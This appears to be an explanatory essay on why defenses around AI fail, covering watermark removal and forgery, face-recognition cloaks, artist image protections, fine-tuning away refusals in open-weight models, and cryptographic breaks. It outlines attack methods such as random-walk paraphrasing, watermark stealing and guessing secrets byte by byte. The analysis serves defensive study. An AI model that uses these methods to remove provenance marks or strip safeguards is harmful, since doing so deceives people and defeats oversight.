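The attack in the proof makes a random change, keeps it if the quality hasn't dropped, and repeats. After enough steps, the text is effectively a random choice from all the good answers, regardless of the starting point. The attacker never used the key, so the key has no influence on which answer comes out. A detector flags such a text no more often than its false positive rate, which is 3 in 100,000 at a threshold of 4. The designer can't fix this by flagging more texts, because the detector would then flag more human writing too.

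If the assumptions hold for answers of at least median quality, the theorem guarantees a success rate of about $(1-\epsilon)/2$, where $\epsilon$ is the false positive rate. The guaranteed rate approaches $1-\epsilon$ if the assumptions hold for nearly all answers.

The attacker doesn't have to preserve the text's meaning. A student with a watermarked essay needs only an unmarked essay that would get the same grade. A propagandist with a particular message has less freedom, but can reject any change that loses the message.

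The assumption about judging quality is plausible, since checking an answer is usually easier than writing one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could ask the watermarked model itself to judge quality. The assumption about small changes fails when a question has only one right answer, but such an answer can't carry a watermark anyway. A more serious gap is that nobody has proved how few steps a real essay needs to lose all trace of its starting point, so the case that the attack works in practice rests on experiments.

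Zhang and colleagues attacked the watermarks in news passages of about 200 tokens generated by Llama-2-7B, a small open model. A weaker model, T5, generated the edits, and another model, trained on human preferences, filtered out the bad ones. The average $z$ fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list scheme, from 8.2 to 1.5 for a variant designed to resist edits, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for a scheme that changes only the source of randomness. GPT-4's comparisons of the texts before and after the attack favored the originals by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. A version of the attack also removed two image watermarks.

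T5 could not have written these passages itself. GPT-4 rated the watermarked text much better than T5's own attempts in all 40 comparisons. This suggests that an attacker can remove a watermark with a model too weak to replace the watermarked one. The experiment doesn't fully prove this, because the quality checks also used GPT-3.5, which is probably a better writer than the watermarked model, Llama-2-7B.

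### Why forgery can do more harm

Removing a watermark only hides where content came from. If someone removes the mark from a fake photograph, viewers are no worse off than if watermarks didn't exist, as long as they don't treat a missing mark as proof that the picture is real. Forging a watermark, however, creates false evidence against somebody, because it makes a detector attribute content to an AI system that never made it.

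A forger could put Claude's watermark on a bomb recipe to embarrass Anthropic, or on a rival's essay to support an accusation of cheating. A government could add an AI watermark to a genuine photograph of a massacre and dismiss it as fake. Google DeepMind's *SynthID-Image* (2025) lists such attacks as threats, including wrongly attributing "a potentially incriminating piece of content".

Forgery is usually harder than removal. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) explains that an attacker can remove a text watermark by rewriting the text, but needs information about the watermark to forge it. In watermark stealing, the attacker gets this information by studying many outputs of the marked model and estimating which words the secret key favors. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) showed that an attacker can use this estimate to forge the mark, by writing with the favored words, or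 to remove it more reliably, by avoiding those words while paraphrasing.

Early stealing methods mostly targeted variants of the green-list scheme, but *DITTO* (2025) forged both green-list marks and SynthID's by training another model to imitate the marked one. According to the survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), Müller and colleagues forged some image watermarks by transferring the signal from a single marked picture to ordinary pictures. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* describes a defense, a statistical test by Gloaguen and colleagues that identifies some forged text.

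Access to a detector also helps forgers. The same paper reports that Pang and colleagues stole a watermark that preserves the model's output probabilities, using a detector that gave a score for each sentence. Unlimited public access lets attackers practice against the detector, but without any public access, an accused student can't check the accusation.

A watermark can also mislead without being forged. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so its translation of a person's article has a real watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warns that press officers who use Claude to translate or tidy their own press releases may add an AI watermark to them. The detector would correctly show that Claude processed the text, but a reader could easily conclude that Claude invented the content.

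### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to make AI-generated content detectable by methods that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The law therefore doesn't require a mark that nobody can remove. Systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2 to comply.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains how companies can meet these requirements. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show another way that they comply with the law. About 190 organizations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Developers of AI systems and organizations that only use them sign separate sections, so some of the 190 have not promised to watermark anything.

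The Code accepts that, for most content, no single technique is good enough. It requires two layers for images, sound, video and text inside files such as PDFs:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Digitally signed metadata | A note attached to the file says that AI made or altered the content | Anyone can lose or delete it, for example by taking a screenshot |
| Invisible watermark | A hidden signal in the content itself | Attackers can remove it and sometimes forge it |

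The watermark complements the signed note because it survives many kinds of copying, while an attacker can easily strip the note. The note in turn protects better against forgery, since forging its signature requires the company's private key. An attacker can still defeat the combination by removing both.

Plain text, such as a chatbot's reply pasted into an email, can't carry metadata, so the Code requires only a watermark for it. The Code exempts texts shorter than 200 tokens, the length in the worked example above. That minimum is sensible, but it excludes most social media posts and many product reviews.

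Companies must provide free detectors and let the public use them on content the public may see. They may limit access to detectors for plain text because these are less reliable, but they must still give access to verified experts such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. The Code describes this limit as temporary and justifies it mainly by the risk of misleading results, though limited access also makes forgery harder.

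Each company has its own key, so someone who finds a suspicious text might have to try a dozen detectors. The Code gives signatories until February 2, 2027, to make their detectors work together. They can do this with a shared service, a common way of sending queries, or a public signal in the content that identifies the right detector.

The Code's rules on robustness are its weakest part. Companies must test their marks against ordinary changes, including compression, cropping, paraphrasing and translation, and against deliberate removal and copying. But the Code sets no minimum success rate, lets each company choose which attacks are plausible, and allows internal benchmarks until better ones exist. Outside testing is optional. Designers of image defenses tested their own work under similar conditions, and the robustness they reported often fell sharply when outsiders attacked.

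The Code also does little to control models that people run on their own computers. Developers of open-source models need only tell users in the documentation not to tamper with metadata markings. Raschka explains in *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works* that this kind of text watermark is applied when tokens are sampled, outside the model itself. Anyone who runs an open model controls the sampling and can leave the watermark out, so a deceiver may not need to remove anything.

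### Claude's watermark

Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. The company applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it to Europe. By November the watermark covered Claude Fable 5.2 and several models released before the August deadline, such as Opus 4.8. According to Axios, OpenAI's watermarking efforts focus more on images and sound than on text.

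Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark has limits. Short passages contain too few word choices for reliable detection. Facts also leave little room for alternative wording, since only "Mathematica" can complete the title of Newton's *Principia*. Code carries less of the watermark than prose because changing a term may break the program, although comments can carry it. If Claude corrects only the grammar of a person's essay, it may add too few words for the watermark to be detected. Light editing probably leaves some of the watermark, but replacing every word removes it.

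A detected mark means only that Claude was probably involved. It doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, or which user asked for it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that the absence of a mark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, since it may come from an older model or someone may have paraphrased it. The detector is in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers, and to companies that need to check their own content.

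Based on these statements, the watermark is a partial defense, and Anthropic's claim for it is modest. Someone who removes the watermark by rewriting the text hasn't disproved that claim, because Anthropic never said the mark would survive rewriting.

### Which uses survive easy removal?

Labeling works when the people who handle the content want the label to survive. A newspaper may want to know which submitted articles involved AI, and most contributors have no reason to hide it. A social media platform can label pictures whose creators never thought about the watermark. AI developers can use watermarks to keep generated text out of their training data, a use that Zhang and colleagues list for weak watermarks. In all these cases, if a few people remove the mark, some content goes unlabeled, but that doesn't make the other labels wrong.

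Statistics about where content comes from can tolerate even more removal. Suppose a researcher checks a million long web articles and finds Claude's mark in 90,000. If separate tests suggest that editing hides the mark in 10% of cases, the researcher would estimate that Claude was involved in about 100,000. If editing actually hides it in 20% of cases, the right number is 112,500, so the estimate is about 11% too low but still useful. At a threshold of 4, only about 30 of the million articles would be false alarms. The count would miss short texts and text from models without watermarks, so it couldn't measure all AI writing.

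A watermark also catches people who don't bother to remove it, such as a student who pastes a chatbot's essay into an assignment. The number of such students will probably fall as removal tools become better known. Paraphrasing a text takes so little effort that only people with almost nothing to gain from removing the watermark will be deterred.

A removable watermark can't be relied on to catch people who are determined to deceive. A political influence operation can run every message through a paraphraser, and a fraudster can use an open model with no watermark. So when a detector finds no watermark, that doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

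A positive result is better evidence, but too weak to justify punishing someone on its own. Someone can forge a mark, and a person who honestly uses AI to edit or translate their own writing can end up with a genuine one. In court, a lawyer could also argue that a paraphrase that keeps the meaning doesn't destroy evidence, so *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested watermarks against such paraphrases. A college or court that finds a mark would still need other evidence, such as drafts or the author's account of how they wrote the text.

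Marking genuine content makes more sense when someone may be trying to deceive viewers. Some camera makers already attach signed records to their pictures, using the same open standard as Anthropic's file labels. A photographer who wants viewers to believe a picture has a reason to keep its record intact. Someone passing off an AI picture as real has a reason to remove its watermark, but would gain nothing by deleting a signed record. A signed record can still mislead, for example if someone photographs a fake picture on a screen.

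## When does a broken defense harm the people who relied on it?

A broken defense can harm the people who relied on it when it is unpatchable, meaning that nobody can repair it after a break because the attacker already holds the protected object. A developer can patch a hosted filter when someone finds a way around it. But if someone alters a photograph to confuse face recognition software and posts it online, they can't change the copy a company has already downloaded, and the company can try new methods on it for years. Artists who treat their pictures to stop AI models from imitating them have the same problem, and so do developers who publish a model's weights. People may also take risks because they trust a defense, such as posting a photograph they would otherwise have kept private.

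### Photos altered against face recognition

Fawkes is a free program from the University of Chicago. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, designed it to protect people from companies like Clearview AI, which had collected more than 3 billion online photos to identify people. Such a company uses a neural network called a feature extractor to turn each face into a list of numbers. Photos of the same person should produce similar lists. Fawkes changes the user's photo $x$ slightly, so that its list resembles the one for a photo $x_T$ of somebody else:

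$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_T),\,\Phi(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad |\delta|<\rho$$

Here $\Phi$ is the feature extractor, $\delta$ is the change, which the designers call a cloak, and $\rho$ limits how visible it may be.

Suppose the extractor gives each face a single number. Alice's real face gets 2, Bob's gets 3, and Fawkes alters the photos Alice posts so that they get 8. A street camera then takes an ordinary picture of Alice, which gets 2.1. The company searches its collection for the photo with the closest number, finds Bob's, and identifies her as Bob. Now suppose a newer extractor is barely affected by the cloak and gives Alice's posted photos 2.2. The same search now identifies her as Alice, although her posted photos haven't changed.

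Shan and colleagues reported that Fawkes gave over 95% protection however the company trained its model, and 100% against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on over 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 trials, they treated one celebrity as a user who had altered every picture posted online. The tools worked against an older extractor, which misidentified ordinary pictures of protected people 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected people.

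The team then played the company's role and adapted to the tools. They used the publicly available tools to alter pictures of half the celebrities, and trained the extractor to treat altered and unaltered pictures of the same person alike. Its error rate for protected users fell to that of the average user. They also trained a detector that recognized altered pictures with 99.8% precision and recall. People could therefore draw attention to themselves by altering their pictures, for example if the police take an interest in people who try to hide.

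A company doesn't even need to know that the tools exist, because it can wait for a better extractor. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised errors only for the extractor it targeted. An update in April 2021 worked every time against its new target and also worked against several other established extractors, but it failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. LowKey worked against MagFace but not against an extractor that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built from CLIP, an OpenAI image model released in the same month as LowKey.

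Updates do little for existing users. According to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026), the Fawkes designers found signs in early 2021 that Microsoft's service had trained against their tool and quickly released a fix. A University of Chicago news item called this a "cat-and-mouse arms race", but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that no arms race is possible, because the company can always go back to older photos. In one test, a user had altered half their photos with the first version of Fawkes and half with the update. The update had previously fooled the extractor every time, but in this test the extractor misidentified the user only 6% of the time.

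The company needs only one usable photo, which could be an unaltered picture posted by a friend or an employer, or one from before the tools existed. Shan and colleagues had acknowledged this limit and advised users to remove tags and unaltered pictures where they could. *LowKey* (2021) states that specially built systems might get around its tool and expresses hope that users will "remain cautious".

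The 2021 tests used tidy celebrity photos with one protected user at a time, which may have made the company's job easier than it would be in practice. But they counted only the extractor's top match, and the police may be satisfied with a list of 50 candidates. The weaknesses from waiting and from old photos don't depend on these details.

### One year of protection for a ten-year secret

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite research showing that faces change slowly enough for a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 to reliably recognize them at 30. Suppose a 20-year-old posts a cloaked photo in January 2027 and wants it to stay useless to face recognition companies for ten years, but the cloak works for only one year. The table compares this case with a hosted filter that also fails after a year.

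| Date | Cloaked photo | Hosted filter |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | The user posts it and a company saves a copy | The developer puts the filter online |
| January 2028 | A new extractor sees through the cloak | An attacker finds a jailbreak |
| A week later | The designers release a better cloak, which doesn't affect the saved copy | The developer patches the filter and the jailbreak stops working |
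| Until January 2037 | The company can identify the user from its copy | The filter works until the next jailbreak |

The cloak protects the user for one year out of ten. If attackers beat the filter every January and the developer takes a week to patch it each time, attackers can get past it for nine weeks in ten years, or less than 2% of the time.

Even the first year is only partly safe, because in 2028 the company can identify the user in camera footage that a shop kept from 2027. The cloak therefore helps against someone who needs a name immediately, such as a stalker with a new photo, but not against someone who can store pictures and wait.

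Switching to a new cloak every year doesn't solve the problem. A user who posts 20 photos a year will have posted 200 after ten years. If each cloak lasts one year, the company can read 180 of them.

An unpatchable defense has to withstand every method that anyone invents while the secret still matters. If there is a 20% chance each year that someone invents a method that beats the cloak, its chance of lasting ten years is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. For a 90% chance of lasting that long, the yearly risk would have to be about 1%. Designers can't test a cloak on extractors that don't exist yet, so they have no good way to show that the risk is that low.

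A year of protection may be enough for things other than faces. A film studio that publishes concept art six months before a premiere may not care if somebody can imitate it two years later. Faces are an especially bad case because they change slowly and people can't replace them.

### Glaze and the artists

Someone can imitate an artist by training an image generator on a few of the artist's pictures until it produces new ones in the same style. Glaze, from the same Chicago group as Fawkes, makes small changes to a picture so that an AI model treats it as having a different style. According to the Glaze website, a model might treat a realistic charcoal portrait as an abstract painting by Jackson Pollock.

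Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). For each of five historical and five living artists, they trained an image generator on 18 protected pictures and had it produce pictures for ten prompts. Five people compared each result with one from a generator trained on the same artist's unprotected work. People would prefer the imitation based on protected art about 50% of the time if the protection did nothing, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

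Glaze's designers had reported that imitations succeeded for 6% of protected pictures and failed for 4% of unprotected ones. By those figures, an imitation trained on protected art should win at most 10% of comparisons with one trained on unprotected art, because it could win only if it succeeded or the other failed. Hönig and colleagues found that it won 30% of the time even when they made no attempt to remove the protection. They had just used a standard training program that differed slightly from the one Glaze's designers used.

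Cleaning the pictures first with widely available image-enlarging software raised the median across artists above 40% for all three tools. A forger who tried four methods and kept the best result did better than with unprotected art, but that compares four attempts with one, so the 40% is the fairer measure. The tools still had a small effect, but artists couldn't rely on it. The cleaning methods also used technology that predated the tools, so forgers may have been able to beat the tools from the day they were released.

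Online crowd workers judged the pictures because most of the artists the team approached didn't want to take part. Hönig and colleagues defend using non-artists by arguing that an artist's customers often aren't artists either. Glaze's designers had criticized an earlier removal method in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), partly because it had little effect on work by artists who weren't well represented in the generator's training data. Hönig and colleagues answered this objection with a method that worked about equally well on living artists (43.5%) and historical ones (42.2%).

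### The Glaze team's replies

The Glaze team confirmed that the attack significantly affected the first version of their tool and had some effect on version 2.0. They added that it often damages the picture, especially faces and textured art, so a forger who removes the protection also loses some of the style. They released version 2.1 with changes aimed at this attack.

The team disagreed more strongly with the view that imperfect protection is worse than none. Virus scanners and spam filters are useful even though attackers sometimes beat them. Artists also lose work to imitators every day. According to the team, artists understand that attacks will continue and will treat their pictures again when a better version of the tool comes out.

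The comparison with spam filters leaves out the main difficulty, which is that an update can't protect pictures that have already been copied. Old spam no longer matters much, but forgers can still use old pictures. An artist who treats an old picture again can replace the copy on their own website, but not the copies that forgers have downloaded or that an internet archive has kept. Version 2.1 therefore helps mainly with new work. This is useful to artists who are starting out or changing their style, but an illustrator with 15 years of pictures online gains much less, because a forger needs only about 18 of them.

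The Glaze team acknowledges on its website that Glaze is "not a permanent solution" and that a future algorithm could expose art that is protected now. The team hopes it will keep working until laws and regulations catch up. That is a better argument than the one about spam filters, because a law can restrict what companies do with copies they already have, which no software update can. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also conclude that people need legislation against face recognition. But a law won't do much to stop an anonymous forger who works on a home computer.

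### Can artists make unlicensed training expensive?

The team's other tool, Nightshade, can succeed without protecting any single picture for long. It alters pictures so that an image generator trained on them learns false associations. Scientific American reports that a few hundred treated pictures can teach a model that a hat is a cake. *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024) reports that the designers intend Nightshade "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data", so that companies find it worthwhile to pay for licenses. Axios' *"Poison pill" could sabotage AI trained with unlicensed images* (2023) reports that Ben Zhao, who leads the project, expected developers to respond with countermeasures and described his goal as putting a price on unethical behavior.

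If cost is the aim, the right test is whether cleaning the pictures costs developers more than licensing them. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, made cleaning much easier. They used the public tools to create many protected pictures and trained a network to recognize what the tools had added. For a new picture $x$, the network estimates the added pattern $\hat\delta$ and subtracts it:

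$$x_{\text{clean}}=x-\hat\delta$$

This works because the added patterns are simpler and more regular than the pictures, as *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. LightShed detected 99.98% of pictures treated with Nightshade and raised no false alarms on untreated ones. It also worked against Glaze.

Suppose a developer has a billion pictures, of which Nightshade has altered 10 million. LightShed would miss about 2,000 of the altered pictures. These would be spread over thousands of subjects, leaving far fewer than the few hundred needed to corrupt any one subject. Suppose also that checking a picture costs a thousandth of a cent and licensing one costs a dollar. Checking all billion would cost $10,000, while licensing the 10 million altered pictures would cost $10 million. Both prices are invented, but the gap is wide enough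 that Nightshade would give this developer little reason to buy licenses.

A developer could also discard every picture that LightShed flags. That would satisfy many artists, who only want companies not to train on their work. For them, Nightshade would work as an enforced opt-out even though the developer had defeated it. LightShed threatens these artists because it can make the pictures usable for training again.

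Removing protection has since become easier still. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose image generators to clean up protected pictures. This defeated six different kinds of protection and outperformed specialized removal tools, including LightShed. More advanced generators did better than older ones. The team also tried to build two protections that would resist the attack, but both failed. Like Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, they stress that the defender "has only one chance to protect the images". As pictures already online become easier to clean, any deterrent that Nightshade provides against using them weakens.

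### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filters and can fine-tune it (train it further). A fairly small amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The developer can publish a safer version later, but attackers will keep the old one.

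Tamper-resistant training tries to make the weights themselves resist this. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues simulated an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusted the weights so that it would fail. In simplified form, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{useful}}(\theta)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A}\big[L_{\text{harm}}(a(\theta))\big].$$

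The weights are $\theta$, and $a(\theta)$ is what they become after a simulated attack $a$ from the set $A$. The first term measures the model's errors on legitimate tasks, which should be low, and the second measures its errors on harmful tasks after the attack, which should be high. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

The method resembles adversarial training for image classifiers, but an attacker who holds the weights has far more freedom. The attacker can choose any training data, any settings and any number of steps, and the set $A$ can include only a few of these attacks. Rando and colleagues point out that this freedom also makes the defenses hard to test, because an evaluator has to check for misleading gradients among the model's weights, and a model often has about 1,000 times as many weights as inputs. They report that attackers had already broken many recently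 proposed defenses by changing the weights and the input together.

An attacker who succeeds once can post the altered model online for anyone to use. In the earlier cost model, a jailbreak's cost $F$ is divided by $n$, the number of times it is used before a patch. No patch will reach the altered copy, so $n$ has no limit, and the cost per use approaches zero as $n$ grows.

Developers can instead filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. An attacker then can't get the material through a jailbreak or a little fine-tuning, and has to find it elsewhere and teach it to the model. This defense also holds up better over time, because improved attack methods can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have.

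The effect of filtering training data depends on the subject. If a developer removes cyberattack material and the model's score on a hacking test falls from 90% to 80%, the model fails twice as many tasks as before but still completes four out of five.

Such a result would not be surprising, because hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which the developer can't remove without ruining the product. Texts about hacking are also easy to find, so someone with the weights could train the model on what the developer left out. Filtering should work better for knowledge that is rare and mostly unrelated to the model's legitimate uses, such as some details of weapons production. For an open-weight model, the hacking score at release matters less than how much fine-tuning an attacker would need to recover the lost skill, which the score doesn't measure.

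### Did people take more risks?

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that Fawkes made some people less private, because users who would otherwise never have put their photos online might do so in the false belief that the tool protects them. Hönig and colleagues likewise warn that insecure tools may mislead artists into thinking it is safe to publish. Both claims are plausible, but neither team measured whether anyone posted more because of a tool.

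People had downloaded Fawkes more than 840,000 times by May 2022, and Glaze and Nightshade a combined 8.8 million times by 2025, according to the LightShed project's website. But download counts don't show how many people used the tools, how much they trusted them, or what they would have posted without them.

There is better evidence that the public received misleading information. In early 2026, BGR recommended Fawkes to readers, nearly four years after its last update. The article repeated the designers' claim of 100% effectiveness against major services and didn't mention the 2021 study. It said that nobody knew how well Fawkes worked against newer AI, and suggested that readers test this by asking a chatbot whether a cloaked photo and the original show the same person. This is a poor test, because a company can save the photo and identify the person with a better model later. A reader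 whose photo passed could become more confident without good reason. *This Free App Protects Your Face From Facial Recognition* (Đuđić, 2026) picked up the story and called Fawkes "a strong deterrent rather than a guarantee", which is more cautious but still too favorable.

The designers of Glaze made mixed statements about its protection. Their website warns that the protection may not last, but also says that adding noise to a picture doesn't break Glaze. Hönig and colleagues had found that noise alone significantly weakened the version they tested. An artist who remembered the claim about noise but not the warning could be too confident in Glaze.

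The harm depends just as much on what users would have done without the tool. Most professional artists would probably have posted their work anyway. "It's not practical to say, 'Don't put your work online,'" one expert told Fast Company Middle East, because artists depend on being visible there. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes the painter Kelly McKernan, who earned money from commissions and prints and posted samples online. More than 50 of McKernan's paintings were already in LAION-5B, a huge collection of images used to train AI models. For an artist in this position, a tool that fails wastes some time and slightly lowers picture quality, but it doesn't expose work that would otherwise have stayed private.

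False assurance could do more damage to users of Fawkes, since private individuals can more easily stay offline. Even then, most of the harm would fall on the minority who had no photos online and posted some because they trusted the tool. Someone who already has unaltered photos online loses little by adding a cloaked one, because companies can identify them anyway.

Harm to a small number of people who post photos only because they have a cloaking tool could outweigh the benefits to everyone else. Suppose each user who would have posted anyway gains one unit of privacy while the tool works, and each user who posts only because of the tool loses 20 units when it fails. The tool then does more harm than good if more than 1 in 21 users, or about 5%, post only because of it. Researchers could estimate this share by offering a tool to a random half of a group of volunteers and comparing how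 many photos each half posts.

For open-weight models, the developer's decision to publish is the one that matters. If a developer would have published its model anyway, filtering the training data makes the release somewhat safer. But another developer might publish a dangerous model only because it trusts a tamper-resistant safeguard. If someone then removes the safeguard, the developer can't take the model back, and the people harmed may never have heard of the model or the safeguard.

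## Why do weak defenses keep being published?

In February 2020, just after helping to break thirteen more image defenses, Carlini tried to explain in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* why conferences kept accepting weak defenses. He wrote that he had expected undeniable progress since the 2018 study. Most designers were now trying to attack their own defenses, but the defenses still failed for the same reasons as before. He blamed the difficulty of testing, a shortage of expert reviewers, and authors' incentives.

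Testing a defense properly means thinking like an attacker, which doesn't come easily to people trained in machine learning. It also takes time, and someone who works on a defense for six months and then breaks it has only a negative result, which conferences rarely publish. Carlini doesn't think anyone sets out to run a bad test. But researchers with limited time will put little of it into work that can keep them from publishing.

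He counted between 50 and 100 defenses submitted to each recent round of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. Suppose a conference receives 75 defenses, all unsound, and sends each to three reviewers chosen at random. If 70% of reviewers can recognize a bad test, about two of the papers will get no such reviewer. If only 30% can, about 26 will. Authors can also send a rejected paper to the next conference. At 30%, a paper submitted three times has a 72% chance of at least once getting three reviewers who can't recognize a bad test.

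Carlini also thinks reviewers asked for too much. As far as he could tell, they accepted a defense only if it claimed to work under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy, and rejected good papers that made narrower claims. Since no known defense works under every threat model, that standard favors false claims.

### How much has changed since 2020?

The shortage of reviewers has probably got worse. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). A fact sheet from NeurIPS (2025) lists 21,921 technical reviewers, about one per paper. Since each paper needs several reviews, each reviewer had to review several papers. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that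 submissions have grown far faster than the number of people qualified to judge them. Security conferences can't guarantee a specialist reviewer either. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* for 2026 warns authors that anyone on the committee may have to review any paper.

None of these figures measures how many reviewers can judge a defense, and that number has surely grown too. The field has its own conference, IEEE SaTML, which held its fourth meeting in 2026, but authors can submit their defenses elsewhere.

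In a 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini said that researchers had become very good at knowing how to test defenses correctly, "if you try hard". Many researchers still don't test that carefully. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) looked for common flaws in security papers that use or study language models. Five flaws each appeared in over 20% of the papers. Two of these were test data that had leaked into a model's training and conclusions about one model based on tests of another. The papers discussed only 15.71% of the flaws that the review found in them.

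Sweeping claims also still get published. Most of the twelve language-model defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025 had been published with reported attack success rates near zero.

Some conferences now do more to encourage candor. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook tells reviewers that authors should generally gain, not lose, by being open about limitations. Authors can also submit a paper as a "Negative Results" contribution, but such papers are expected to meet a high bar and help readers understand the result. A designer who breaks their own defense in a familiar way would therefore still struggle to publish.

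The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which accepted Sabre in 2024, prints a short statement with each accepted paper. The statement gives the committee's reasons for accepting the paper and any remaining concerns. This helps readers only if a reviewer noticed that the test was weak.

### Half of the schemes in a cryptography contest failed

Frequent breaks don't necessarily mean that a field is failing. In 2017 the US standards agency NIST published 69 encryption and signature schemes for anyone to attack, all meant to resist future quantum computers. Researchers had attacked eight of them by the end of that year, some within days (Bernstein and Lange, 2020, *Crypto horror stories*). Bernstein (2023) counted how many had failed by November 2023 in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*.

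| Group | Schemes | Known to be broken |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Still unbroken after the first round | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| Of those 48, chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 (36%) |
| Of those 48, not chosen | 20 | 2 (10%) |

A scheme counts as broken here if its smallest proposed version is known to be easier to break than AES-128, a standard cipher with a 128-bit key. NIST had set that minimum in advance and estimated that breaking AES-128 takes $2^{143}$ elementary operations. Designers also had to state what an attacker should be unable to do, such as forge a signature. Experts can still disagree about how to count operations, but Bernstein lists a demonstrated attack for 20 of the 33 schemes, so there is little to dispute in those cases.

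Expert selection didn't guarantee safety, since the schemes NIST chose for the second round did worse than the ones it passed over. Bernstein, who had his own schemes in the contest, suggests that NIST may have put speed ahead of security. He also notes that four of the ten failures came at once because the schemes were closely related, and that the schemes NIST chose may have attracted more attackers.

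### How SIKE fell

One of the ten was SIKE, a method for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. Alice and Bob start from the same public elliptic curve. Each takes a secret walk through a vast network of related curves and publishes the curve where the walk ended. As far as anyone knows, finding a route between two such curves is extremely hard. But to agree on the key, each also has to publish where the walk carried certain points of the starting curve.

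In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed how to use Bob's published points to test a guess about part of his walk. Sutherland (2022) explains the method in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*. The attacker joins two curves into a more complicated surface and follows a path that depends on the guess. A 1997 theorem implies that if the guess is right, the path ends at a surface that splits back into two curves. A wrong guess almost never leads to such a surface.

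Bob's key can be written in base 3. In the version called SIKEp434, it has 137 digits, so there are about $2\times10^{65}$ possible keys. The attacker can confirm one or two digits at a time, so roughly 300 tests are usually enough to find the key. Castryck and Decru's program broke SIKEp434 in about an hour on a single processor core, and the strongest version in about 20 hours. NIST had advanced SIKE to the fourth round of the contest just weeks earlier.

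The break also showed that the flaw lay in the published points, which researchers had always worried about. Two years earlier, *Improved torsion-point attacks on SIDH variants* (de Quehen, Kutas et al., 2020) had used the same kind of information to break a related scheme for groups of six or more people. Another relative, CSIDH, publishes no such points, and *MCSI* (2026) notes that the 2022 attacks didn't affect it. Researchers therefore knew which part of the field to abandon and which to keep. They learn much less when another image defense fails through gradient masking.

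A more recent case shows the same process working with an AI attacker. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review in a later NIST contest. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview found and checked the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack reduced the expected work of breaking a small version of HAWK from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, and designers would have to double the key size to restore the original security. In *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, Wetmore (2026) of the security company Entrust reports that the HAWK team withdrew the scheme and argues that the evaluation had worked. No product used HAWK, so nobody had to replace anything.

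### Software protections that attackers can bypass

Cryptographers usually drop a scheme after a serious break, but software engineers often keep a protection that attackers know how to get around. Three well-known examples protect against memory errors, bugs that let an attacker's input spill into parts of memory where it doesn't belong.

A stack canary is a secret number stored next to the return address, which tells a program where to continue after a subtask. Input that overflows into the address usually changes the canary first, and the program shuts down if the canary has changed. A typical canary has seven random bytes, or about $7\times10^{16}$ possible values. But some servers replace a crashed process with a copy that has the same canary. As with SIKE, the secret is then easy to find because an attacker can check it piece by piece. The attacker guesses one byte at a time and watches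 for crashes, which takes at most $7\times256$, or 1,792, attempts.

Address randomization puts a program's code and data in unpredictable places, so an attacker doesn't know which addresses to target. In 2004 Hovav Shacham and colleagues defeated a version with 16 random bits in an average of 216 seconds. With 28 random bits, which is common on newer machines, the same guessing would take $2^{12}$ times as long, or about ten days of constant crashes. Attackers therefore usually look for a second bug that reveals an address.

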